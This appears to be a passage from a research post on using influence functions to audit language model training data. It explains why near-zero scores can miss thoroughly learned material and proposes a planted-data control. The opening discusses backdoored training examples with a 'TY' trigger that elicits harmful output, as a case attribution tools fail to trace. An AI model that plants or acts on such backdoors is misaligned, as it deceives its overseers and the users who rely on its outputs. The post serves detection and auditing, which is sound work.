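Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to gradient length, because shorter responses have larger gradients when the code averages over tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, since LESS ignores gradient length and still did badly on the backdoor. Li and colleagues also point out that the backdoor examples closely resemble the clean ones.

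A low loss on the planted examples could have contributed, but the trigger rates don't establish that the loss was low. Many different responses count as harmful, so a model can produce one every time without confidently predicting any particular training response. Testing this explanation would require the target probabilities on the planted examples at the time of scoring.

The new method's success doesn't settle the matter either. It combines a gradient with a hidden state. The gradient contains the residual, so it shrinks as the model becomes certain, but the hidden state doesn't. At very high confidence, a cosine over both would compare almost only the hidden states. That might make the method robust to a low loss, but it would then measure similarity more than influence. Finding the backdoor examples doesn't show that it measures influence, since a keyword search for "TY" would have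 found them too.

### What a near-zero score rules out

If the calculation is accurate, a near-zero influence score shows only that giving the example slightly more or less weight now would have no noticeable effect. It does not show what the model learned from the example or what would happen if the example were removed along with similar ones. Similarly, a near-zero gradient for an activation does not show what replacing the activation would do.

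Influence functions have been proposed as a way to check whether a model does well on a benchmark because the test questions were in its training data. A question that the model has memorized has a loss near zero, so the documents that contain it may get very low influence scores. The check could therefore miss the clearest cases of contamination.

The other is to find out why a model gives a distorted account of some event. If certain documents score highly, the model may have absorbed propaganda. If none do, an auditor might conclude that the training data contained little about the event and the model made up its answer. But the scores could also be low because hundreds of documents repeated the same account and the model learned it thoroughly.

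Auditors can check for several of these explanations before they treat a low score as evidence of irrelevance.

| Possible reason for a near-zero score | Check |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the training text almost perfectly | Compute the logit margin of the relevant tokens, then rank again with the log-odds loss |
| Many documents teach the same thing | Remove the whole group and retrain |
| The model learned the behavior before the first checkpoint | Test that checkpoint for the behavior |
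| The measured output is at its minimum | Measure a different output, or average along a path |
| Attention is saturated, or effects cancel | Replace the activation and rerun the model |

### A control with planted data

An auditor who reports that a tool found nothing needs to know whether it would have found something. A direct way to check is to plant data that the model learns almost perfectly, then see whether the tool recovers it. The handwritten zeros in the MNIST experiment served this purpose for image classifiers. A version for language models could work as follows:

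1. Invent several facts or behaviors that the model doesn't have, and confirm that it doesn't have them.
2. Write training documents that teach them in varied wording. Add decoys that share the same names, format and length but teach something else, so that a keyword search can't easily succeed.
3. Train one model with the planted documents and another without them, to confirm that they cause the behavior.
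4. Save checkpoints when the tokens that carry the planted information reach target probabilities of about 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9999. The document's average loss is too coarse for this.
5. Run the tool at each checkpoint and record how many planted documents it ranks above the decoys and the ordinary data.

If the tool finds the documents at 0.9 but misses them at 0.9999, the model's growing confidence is the likely cause. If it misses them at every level, something else is wrong. Repeating the last step with the log-odds loss would help separate the confidence factor from other changes during training.

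Auditors need to choose the number of copies carefully, because adding copies makes the model more confident but also makes each copy more redundant. They can separate these effects by comparing one document that appears fifty times in training with fifty different documents that appear once each.

A tool that passes the control by recovering all of 20 independent plants could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 plants, the limit is about 5%. These limits apply only to data that resembles the plants and that the model predicts with similar confidence.

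Auditors often can't repeat a model's pretraining, so they have to plant the data during fine-tuning. This tests whether the tool works when the loss is low, but not whether it can trace something the model learned much earlier. To see how quickly the tool becomes less able to trace the planted data, auditors could train the model further on ordinary data and test the tool again.
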